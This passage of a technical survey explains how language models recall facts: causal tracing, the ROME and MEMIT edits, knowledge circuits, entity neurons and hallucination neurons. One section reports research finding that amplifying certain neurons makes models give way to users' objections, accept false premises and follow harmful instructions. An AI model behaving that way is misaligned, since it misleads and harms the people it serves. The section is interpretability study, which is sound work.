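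In a trace of this prompt by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. The difference, 0.922, is the total effect of the noise. The indirect effect of a state is the amount by which restoring it alone raises the probability:

$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

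If restoring some state brought the probability back to 0.50, for example, its indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the total. The prompt has nine tokens, so tracing every state takes 9 × 28 = 252 restoration runs.

Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, because with much weaker noise the corrupted run differed too little from the clean one to measure anything.

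### The peak at the end of the subject

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs.

| Restored part | Position and layer | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One state of the residual stream | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
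| Ten consecutive MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 points |

(An appendix gives a lower figure for the single state, equivalent to 6.5 points.)

Restoring states near the top of the model at the last token of the prompt also had large effects. This is expected because the model makes its prediction there, so restoring the last state brings back the clean answer whatever happened earlier. The new finding was the peak at the last subject token, which in the example would be "le", the first position with access to the whole name.

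"Middle layers" is a loose description, because restoring a single MLP block had almost no effect. The value reported around layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, about a fifth of the model. The best place to restore also varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues chose the best run of ten MLP outputs separately for each prompt, the answer's probability rose to 23.6% on average, close to its clean value, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed place. Part of that gap is due to selection, since picking the highest of many noisy values inflates the average, but some individual traces clearly differ from the usual pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her.

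### Why the peak looked like recall

A state in layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Restoring it shows that the state carries useful information, but not which part of the model put it there. Meng and colleagues therefore restored states again while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with the attention outputs made no similar difference. This suggests that a low-layer state only identifies the Space Needle, and that the MLP blocks above it must add something before the state is useful for the answer.

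Meng and colleagues used these results to propose that middle MLP blocks take in a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of that subject to the residual stream, and that attention heads in higher layers then copy the result to the last position. They also conjectured that the order of the middle layers hardly matters, so any one of them could hold any fact.

The MLP blocks at "le" have no information about the words "is in the city of", which come later. On this theory, they must therefore add many properties of the Space Needle at once, and later parts of the model must select the relevant one. The tracing experiment does not test that selection. It also doesn't show whether the state at "le" contains "Seattle", since an attention head that carries the state to the last position could itself turn "Space Needle" into "Seattle". In GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX,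 attention in the first layers had a more visible effect at the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues say attention weights may hold more of the facts in those models.

### The ROME edit

If a middle MLP block maps a subject to its properties, changing that block should make it possible to give the subject a new property. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) does this by changing the block's second matrix, $W$. This matrix multiplies $k$, the vector of the block's neuron activations, and the block adds the result, $Wk$, to the residual stream. ROME treats $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as the value stored under it, so a key is a pattern of activations across the whole block, whereas in the work on knowledge neurons each neuron had its own key.

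To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method needs a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It computes $k_*$ by running the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the activations at the last token. It finds $v_*$ by optimisation, adjusting the block's output at that token until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

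The remaining problem is to change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$ while other keys keep their values as far as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the existing keys and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training made $W$ the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means

$$WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$$

The new matrix $\hat W$ should minimise the same error under the condition $\hat Wk_*=v_*$. The condition adds a term with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier):

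$$\hat WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C=KK^{\top}$ gives $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Solving for $\hat W$ and choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the condition leads to

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is one column vector times one row vector. Nobody has the full list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

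The formula also shows how far an edit spreads. For any other key $k$, the block's output moves by the full correction $v_*-Wk_*$ multiplied by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Suppose a block has only two neurons, and both have an activation of 1 on the Space Needle, so $k_*=(1,1)$. Another landmark has the key $(1,0)$. Without $C$, the other landmark would receive half of the correction. Now suppose the first neuron's mean squared activation on general text is four times the second's, and $C$ is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The other landmark's share falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. $C$ therefore shifts the edit towards neurons that are active on the subject but less active on general text.

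To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and with questions about similar subjects. The results below are for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements.

| Editing method | Prefers the new answer | Also on paraphrases | Keeps the right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
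| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME is the only method in the table that does well in all three columns. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he invented the first vaccine, and it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before. However, "prefers" only means that the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the unedited model already preferred the false answer in 22.2% of cases.

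Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at other layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token, and edits around layer 18, close to the peak of the tracing effect, generalized best to paraphrases. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored in those blocks. But ROME chooses $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the model output "Paris", and that search could succeed in a layer that never held the original fact. The edit also works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

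The same group's *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which makes many edits together and spreads them over several layers. As *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives it, the update for one layer is

$$\Delta=(M-WK_*)K_*^{\top}(C+K_*K_*^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $K_*$ and $M$ now hold the keys and values of all the new facts. For a single fact this reduces to ROME's formula with 1 added to the denominator, so MEMIT fits the new value alongside the old ones without enforcing it exactly. It can insert thousands of facts in one pass, but according to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), repeated batches cause growing drift in the model's unrelated behaviour.

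### How the answer reaches the last position

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from the subject to the prediction. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. Their main tool, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another over a range of layers. If this greatly lowers the answer's probability, important information normally passes between those positions in those layers.

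On a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%. The effect was largest in fairly early layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

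To see what the subject's state contains by then, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last subject token and took the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share grew across the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP blocks at this position reduced the share by about 88% on average, compared with less than 30% for attention. This supports the role of MLP blocks in Meng and colleagues' theory, but indicates that much of their contribution comes from earlier layers.

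The last step is extraction. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the subject's state at the time of extraction, so the attention layers were not simply copying a finished answer. A head's own weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer in 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's.

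The rank of 1,000 is hard to reconcile with any simple account of where the fact is. The fact may be fully present in the subject's state in a form that the logit lens cannot read, in which case the heads only convert it. Or the state may hold little more than the identity of Beats Music and some loosely related words, and the heads supply "Apple". The top-50 measure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it counts any word that goes with the subject. For the minority of extractions in which a head's weights contain the link, at least part of the stored fact is probably in attention, which only transports information in the theory behind ROME.

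### Circuits that combine heads and MLP blocks

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits instead of a single location. They treated GPT-2 Medium as a network of connections between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output. They went through the connections in order, setting each to zero and removing it permanently if the log-probability of the right answer barely fell. The remaining connections formed a circuit for a whole relation, such as the one between countries and their languages.

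The circuits had less than 10% of the original connections. On the facts used to build them, they ranked the right answer among the top ten tokens in 73% of cases on average, compared with 98% for the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on new facts. The circuits contained "mover" heads, which attend from the last position to the subject and carry information over, and "relation" heads, which attend to the words for the relation. They also contained MLP blocks at many depths. In GPT-2 the answer's rank improved gradually over the layers, whereas in TinyLLaMA, a small Llama-type model, most of the improvement came in a few layers.

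The results on new facts are less consistent.

| Relation | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Country and language | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark and country | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country and capital | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 relations | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that a circuit can beat the full model because other parts add noise. Another possible explanation is that the stripped-down model makes language names in general more likely after a question about languages. There are few common languages, so a top-ten test would often count this as success even if the circuit held no information about the country. The fruit circuit fails on new fruits and does little better on the fruits used to build it, scoring 0.20 against the full model's 1.00. The procedure evidently removed connections that this relation needs. The circuits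 are good evidence that recall involves heads and MLP blocks together, but weaker evidence that each circuit contains the knowledge of its relation.

Yao and colleagues also examined a circuit after a ROME edit. The new answer entered the residual stream at the edited layer, and mover heads then carried it to the last position. An edit thus seems to move information the same way ordinary recall does, even if it adds that information at a different place.

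### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only on average across many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two agree for individual facts. If tracing locates the Space Needle's city in layer 17 and Beats Music's owner in layer 5, editing should work best at layer 17 for the first fact and at layer 5 for the second.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately in nine layers between the first and the last. For each fact and layer, they recorded the tracing effect, as a share of the total effect, and the rewrite score. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. They then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained.

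| Information used to predict ROME's success | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer ROME edited is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1 percentage points of the variance in edit success. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects tended to be slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

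These figures make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among facts for the trace to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are therefore more convincing. They tested ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was left to explain, yet the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tests with another model, another dataset and a localisation method based on zeroing led to the same conclusion.

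In Hase and colleagues' view, tracing shows where a state carries information about a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights will alter the answer. They therefore do not conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered over five or ten others, and write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also credit tracing with pointing to the last subject token, which is the best position for ROME on average, although they did not test this fact by fact.

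*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers a partial reply, based on models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers well beyond those that tracing picked out. The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, since it compares whole layers and not individual facts, and two curves that rise and fall smoothly over the same layers will often correlate strongly. Still, it shows that tracing can be a fair guide to which layer to edit in some models, though one has to run the edits to find out which models those are.

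The objection extends beyond facts and MLP blocks. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined a method that makes the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes. With the original intervention, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, the random sets did about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, each of five was enough on its own, and none of the five had scored well on the probes.

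Truthfulness is a general tendency, so these numbers don't carry over directly to single facts, but the lesson about controls does. The original intervention favoured the probed heads because it relied on the same statistics as the probes. ROME takes the rest of the model into account when it searches for $v_*$, which makes it closer to the optimised edits. We can therefore learn little about a layer from ROME's success there without trying the other layers too.

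### Whether an edit replaces the old fact

RippleEdits, a test set by Cohen and colleagues, checks whether a model that has been edited to change one fact also gets the consequences right. If the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model should also place it in France and say that visitors need euros. According to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), the test set's "logical generalisation" measure covers facts that follow from the edit by a logical rule, and its "compositionality" measure covers questions that combine the edit with a second fact. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest category.

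*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known entities. It compares MEMIT with its own method and with AlphaEdit, an earlier attempt to protect existing facts.

| Measure | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality, first type | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality, second type | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Other names for the subject | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

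The best method gets only about a quarter of the logical consequences right. The row of zeros may mean complete failure, but it could also come from a category with very few usable questions.

Edits are also sensitive to wording. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) found that ROME's success rate, above 99% on the original prompts, fell by 39% when the question referred to the subject in another way and by 10.2% after a long stretch of unrelated text. ROME's formula predicts this kind of failure, because a different name for the Space Needle produces a different key, which receives only part of the correction. Reordering the words in the subject's name lowered the success rate by 87%, but this is less worrying because it isn't clear that a scrambled name should still refer to the same thing.

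A model could fail tests of an edited fact's consequences even if the edit completely replaced the old fact. It may store "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the Space Needle is in the United States" as two separate associations, just as it stores a fact and its reverse separately. Replacing the first would then leave the second in place.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, offer more direct evidence. They trained a single mask across thousands of edits to make the model prefer the original answers again by setting a small share of the edited layer's weights to zero. On edits not used in training, the original answer overtook the new one in 68–82% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the edit came from ROME or MEMIT. The model's original top token returned, which is a stricter test, in 60–78% of cases. Keeping the mask in place while ROME made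 its edits cut ROME's success from 98% to 38%.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress facts without overwriting them. In their account, the edited block writes an unusually strong signal, which attention in later layers then amplifies. On GPT-2 XL, the new answers had a mean probability of 0.87 after a ROME edit, while the original answers had a mean of only 0.045 before editing. ROME's objective encourages such a strong signal because the search for $v_*$ rewards every further increase in the new answer's probability.

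One mask works even on unseen facts, which is good evidence that ROME edits share a mechanism, although those facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts. It is less clear where the original answers come from. ROME adds a matrix to $W$, and the original weights remain part of the sum, so the fact might return from the edited block or from layers that the edit didn't change. Holmov and colleagues favour the unedited layers, where MLP contributions followed similar paths for old and new answers. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also finds that attention in the middle and later layers provides most of the support for the new answer. But it finds that MLP blocks and attention both suppress the old answer in the middle layers, which is hard to reconcile with MLP blocks behaving as they did before the edit.

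In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered the model's original answer for about 80% of the edited facts they tested, across three models and five editing methods, without changing the edited weights. An edit can therefore pass the usual tests without removing the old information, which matters most when the edit was meant to delete personal data.

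## Entity cells: neurons for particular people and places

The search for knowledge neurons varies only the wording of a single fact, so it can't easily distinguish a neuron that stores Ireland's capital from one that responds to Ireland in general. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) kept the entity fixed and varied the attribute in the prompt. They call a neuron an entity cell if it responds to one entity and adds information about that entity to the residual stream. The name alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

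### Scoring neurons for steadiness

For each entity, Yona and colleagues fill in templates such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and record every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Neurons differ widely in their usual activation, so the researchers convert each value $a$ into $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 general statements. The stability score is

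$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. The score is high if the neuron is strongly active on the entity and about equally active whatever the attribute. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate for that entity.

The 200 entities are popular and come mostly from PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata. They are 48 people, 82 places, six organisations and 64 others, many of which are film titles. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers (numbered from 0) and about 530,000 neurons, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the neurons for "Power" and "Saw".

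The template list has 100 attributes, but the search used only two prompts per entity, which makes the score unreliable. With two values, the formula becomes $S=(z_1+z_2)^2/(2\,|z_1-z_2|)$. A neuron with values of 10 and 9 scores 181, while a much weaker one with values of 3.00 and 2.99 scores 1,794. Among half a million neurons, some weak ones are likely to score high by chance, so a high score is only a reason to test a neuron further.

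Yona and colleagues point out that the architecture doesn't force the top neurons into the early layers. The score may still favour those layers. In layer 1, the vector at "Trump" depends mostly on the name, but in later layers, attention heads have mixed in more of "The origin of", so activations vary more between prompts. A neuron in layer 15 could be just as specific to Trump and still score lower. This can't fully explain the pattern, because the same score found deeper and more spread-out neurons in the four models from outside the Qwen family.

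### Reversing a neuron and switching it on

To test whether recall about an entity depends on a candidate neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. Their recall score is 1.0 for the intact model, and its baseline is the model's performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. When they applied a factor of −3 to the candidate for Barack Obama, neuron 10,941 in layer 2, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required a clear loss of recall about the entity without a general breakdown of the model.

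The test shows that these neurons have a strong and selective influence on recall, but it doesn't establish Yona and colleagues' conclusion that they are necessary for it. A factor of 0 would remove a neuron's contribution. A factor of −3 changes the residual stream by four times as much and pushes it away from what the neuron normally adds, so the model might still cope if the neuron were merely absent. The 131 also aren't independent evidence about depth, because the filter itself included a check for early layers. None of the 16 candidates in layer 0 passed it.

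The opposite test switches a neuron on when the prompt doesn't name the entity. In "Who is the spouse of X?", the researchers replaced the vector at "X" with an average over many entities and then activated the Obama neuron. They tried nine strengths, from the neuron's typical value on prompts about Obama to 200 times as far from its average, and kept the best one for each entity.

There were 262 questions about the 131 entities. When the entity's name was in the question, the first token of a right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 109 of the questions. Yona and colleagues report the main result on those 109.

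| State at the placeholder | Right answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right neuron | 63.3% |

One neuron was usually enough. Activating five together raised the number of successful entities only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

Because the wrong neurons fail, this is good evidence that the right neuron carries information about who X is, but weaker evidence about how well the model can then recall facts. Choosing the strength separately for each entity inflates the success rate, as well as the gap between the right and wrong neurons unless the wrong ones get the same search. The model may also pass a top-five test on first tokens through mere association. For example, if the neuron makes every word connected with Obama more likely, "Michelle" could enter the top five on a question that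 calls for a person's name.

Even if the result is correct, the neuron need not store the name of Obama's wife. The same neuron works for different questions about him, so other parts of the model must combine its output with the relation being asked about and supply the answer. Yona and colleagues therefore describe these neurons as access points to facts that may be spread over many parts of the model.

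### The entity or the last word of its name

If an entity cell stands for a person or place, it should respond to other ways of writing the name. The search found the same neuron for most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama". It also found one neuron for both the acronym and the full name of the FBI, and another for "Paris" in several scripts. These three cases were hand-picked, but they show that these neurons are not each tied to one string of letters.

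Some entities in the full list of 200 share a neuron: Japan with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which may matter because the search reads activations at the last token. The neuron that Troy shares with Helen passes the suppression test for the city but not for the woman, which suggests that it has little to do with her. But Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, so the last word doesn't always determine which neuron the search finds.

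### Weaker results in other models

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions barely changed the pattern. The top neuron stayed the same for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 candidates passed the suppression test. Qwen3-8B also had its candidates in early layers, but their effects were weaker, and Yona and colleagues illustrated suppression with London and Paris because the comparison of Obama and Trump was too noisy. Outside the Qwen family, far fewer candidates passed. In the table, an entity passes the activation test if switching on up to five neurons restores at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and beats both controls.

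| Model | Pass suppression, out of 200 | Of these, pass activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo's success rate on the activation test was slightly higher than Qwen's, but suppressing its neurons also damaged recall about the control entity. In these four models, other forms of a name led to the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be responsible. Entity cells are therefore well supported for popular entities in one model and its fine-tuned version, but much less so elsewhere.

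### Why facts turn up in early, middle and top layers

The knowledge neurons in BERT were mostly near the top, causal tracing pointed to the middle of GPT-2 XL, and entity cells are near the bottom of Qwen2.5. These findings don't contradict each other, because the methods examine different token positions, and each position shows a different step of recall. For instance, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) found attention heads that bring the topic, such as a country's name, to the last token of the prompt.

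| Work | Model | Position | What the method detects | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | End of the entity's name | Neurons that respond steadily to one entity | 0–5 of 28 |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | End of the subject | MLP outputs that restore the answer after noise | Around 17 of 48 |
| Lv and colleagues | GPT-2, OPT, Llama-2 | End of the prompt | Heads that bring over the topic | Middle to deep |
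| Dai and colleagues | BERT | The blank | Neurons that raise the answer's probability | Mostly the topmost of 12 |

On the Ireland prompt, a model needs only the country's name to recognise it, so a few layers can be enough. The later steps of recall need more layers. A search at the answer position for neurons that affect the probability of "Dublin" will tend to find neurons near the output. All four rows of the table could therefore be true of a single model.

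Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. Meng and colleagues describe a peak around layer 17 of 48, about a third of the way up, as being in the middle layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes the same finding as one about early layers.

Choe and colleagues also found that results differ between models even when the method and token position stay the same. They ran causal tracing at the last subject token on 17 models, with 100 facts that the models recalled correctly. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP blocks had the largest effects. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more, and its effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

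A follow-up test did not confirm this. When Choe and colleagues restored a state but kept the early attention outputs at their corrupted values, the Qwen models lost little of the effect. They attribute this to the test not fully suppressing attention. When they instead zeroed attention or MLP outputs five layers at a time, the results favoured attention. This second test measures how many of the top 50 tokens suit the subject, so it doesn't directly show that attention supplies the fact.

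Early attention can play an important role in Qwen even if entity cells sit in its early MLP blocks, because attention has to bring "Barack" to the position of "Obama" before a neuron there can respond to the full name. Causal tracing adds noise to the whole name, so restoring that attention output could give the later layers the subject's identity even if attention stores nothing about him. Choe and colleagues also used a much smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion weights, in their main comparison.

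### Single neurons or learned features

Superposition predicts that most neurons serve several functions, which is a reason to distrust any search for single neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random neurons with 100 random sparse-autoencoder features and found the features significantly easier to interpret on average. In a smaller sample inspected by hand, the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

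However, a random sample of 100 neurons would most likely contain no entity cells, even if Qwen2.5-7B has one for each of the 200 entities, so it would reveal little about them. The tests on entity cells also don't show that the Obama neuron does only one job. Turning it off could leave recall about Trump unharmed even if the neuron also helped with punctuation.

Counting how many units a circuit needs is a different way to compare neurons with features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m(C)$ be the right verb's average lead in logits when every unit outside the circuit $C$ has its mean activation, $m(\varnothing)$ the lead when all units do, and $m(M)$ the lead in the intact model. The circuit's faithfulness is

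$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A good circuit scores close to 1. Ablating the circuit and keeping everything else should give a score close to 0.

By this measure, about 200 neurons were nearly perfect, and the circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of neurons partly to earlier work that often used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those coordinates.

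The rest of the improvement came from a better attribution method, RelP. For each prompt, it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers, so it needs one backward pass to compute the scores, where integrated gradients took ten. In a gated MLP, a plain gradient would count a neuron's contribution twice, so RelP halves it. The double counting occurs because, with the nonlinear factor $s$ fixed, the neuron's activation is $h=s\,g(x)\,u(x)$, where $g$ and $u$ are linear. Multiplying the input by $t$ multiplies $h$ by $t^2$, so the slope at $t=1$ is $2h$. Arora and colleagues ran the final ablations on the original model, so these approximations affect only which neurons they selected.

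Results on Gemma 2 were similar. But agreement is a simple grammatical choice, and the prompts followed four templates. The neuron circuits also did not include attention heads, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

A second experiment is closer to factual recall. The researchers asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and used attribution to select 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 such questions.

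The individual neurons were less specific than their groups' names suggest. One "Dallas" neuron responded mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responded mainly to words ending in "un". In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, Dallas has a candidate neuron that passes the suppression test. Llama may identify Dallas through a combination of broader neurons, which would fit its poor results in the search for entity cells. But the two experiments' methods are too different to confirm this.

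Learned features and neurons may also be less distinct than the debate implies. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are dictionaries of features trained to reproduce what an MLP block computes. Some of the features matched single neurons in both their input and output directions. The strongest neuron activations accounted for most of the model's computation and were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder's activations. A neuron may thus have a clear role when it is among the most active, even if it is hard to label from the texts that activate it weakly.

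### Do hallucination neurons carry over between domains?

Other researchers have claimed that individual neurons are linked to something much broader than a person or place. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict when a model will hallucinate (give a plausible but false answer). They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model answered trivia questions. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to separate right from wrong answers, with a penalty that reduces most neurons' weights to zero. Fewer than one in 1,000 neurons kept a positive weight.

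Across six models, these neurons identified wrong answers to new trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for random neurons. Accuracy on biomedical questions was 66–76%. Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore see them as neurons for excessive compliance.

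Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested the method on six domains in five models. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers averaged 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 when applied to another domain. Transfer between law and science was better, at about 0.7. Setting the neurons to zero hardly changed how often three of the models hallucinated.

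Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But their domains also involve different types of task, including trivia, moral judgements and detecting vulnerable code. On a task with two possible answers, a classifier could learn which answer the model tends to get wrong, which would be useless or misleading on other tasks. That might explain why one classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, far worse than guessing.

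Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested only question answering in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* and found better transfer. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on web questions. But when they ran the search separately on each of the three datasets, no neuron appeared in all three results.

The classifier's penalty explains how both can be true. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, one is enough for the classifier, and small differences in the training data determine which one it keeps. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three searches, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. Other domains may therefore share the signal even where the lists of neurons differ. This also weakens any claim that hallucination depends on the particular neurons in a list.

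The causal effects were small and hard to interpret. Suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, but if those neurons caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers, as a control, gave 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their set may include some that predict right answers, and suppressing those could lower accuracy. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical questions, likewise found that how strongly neurons signalled hallucination did not predict their effect on the answers, although it tested only interventions on neurons in a single layer.

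## Induction heads: how attention heads continue a repeated pattern

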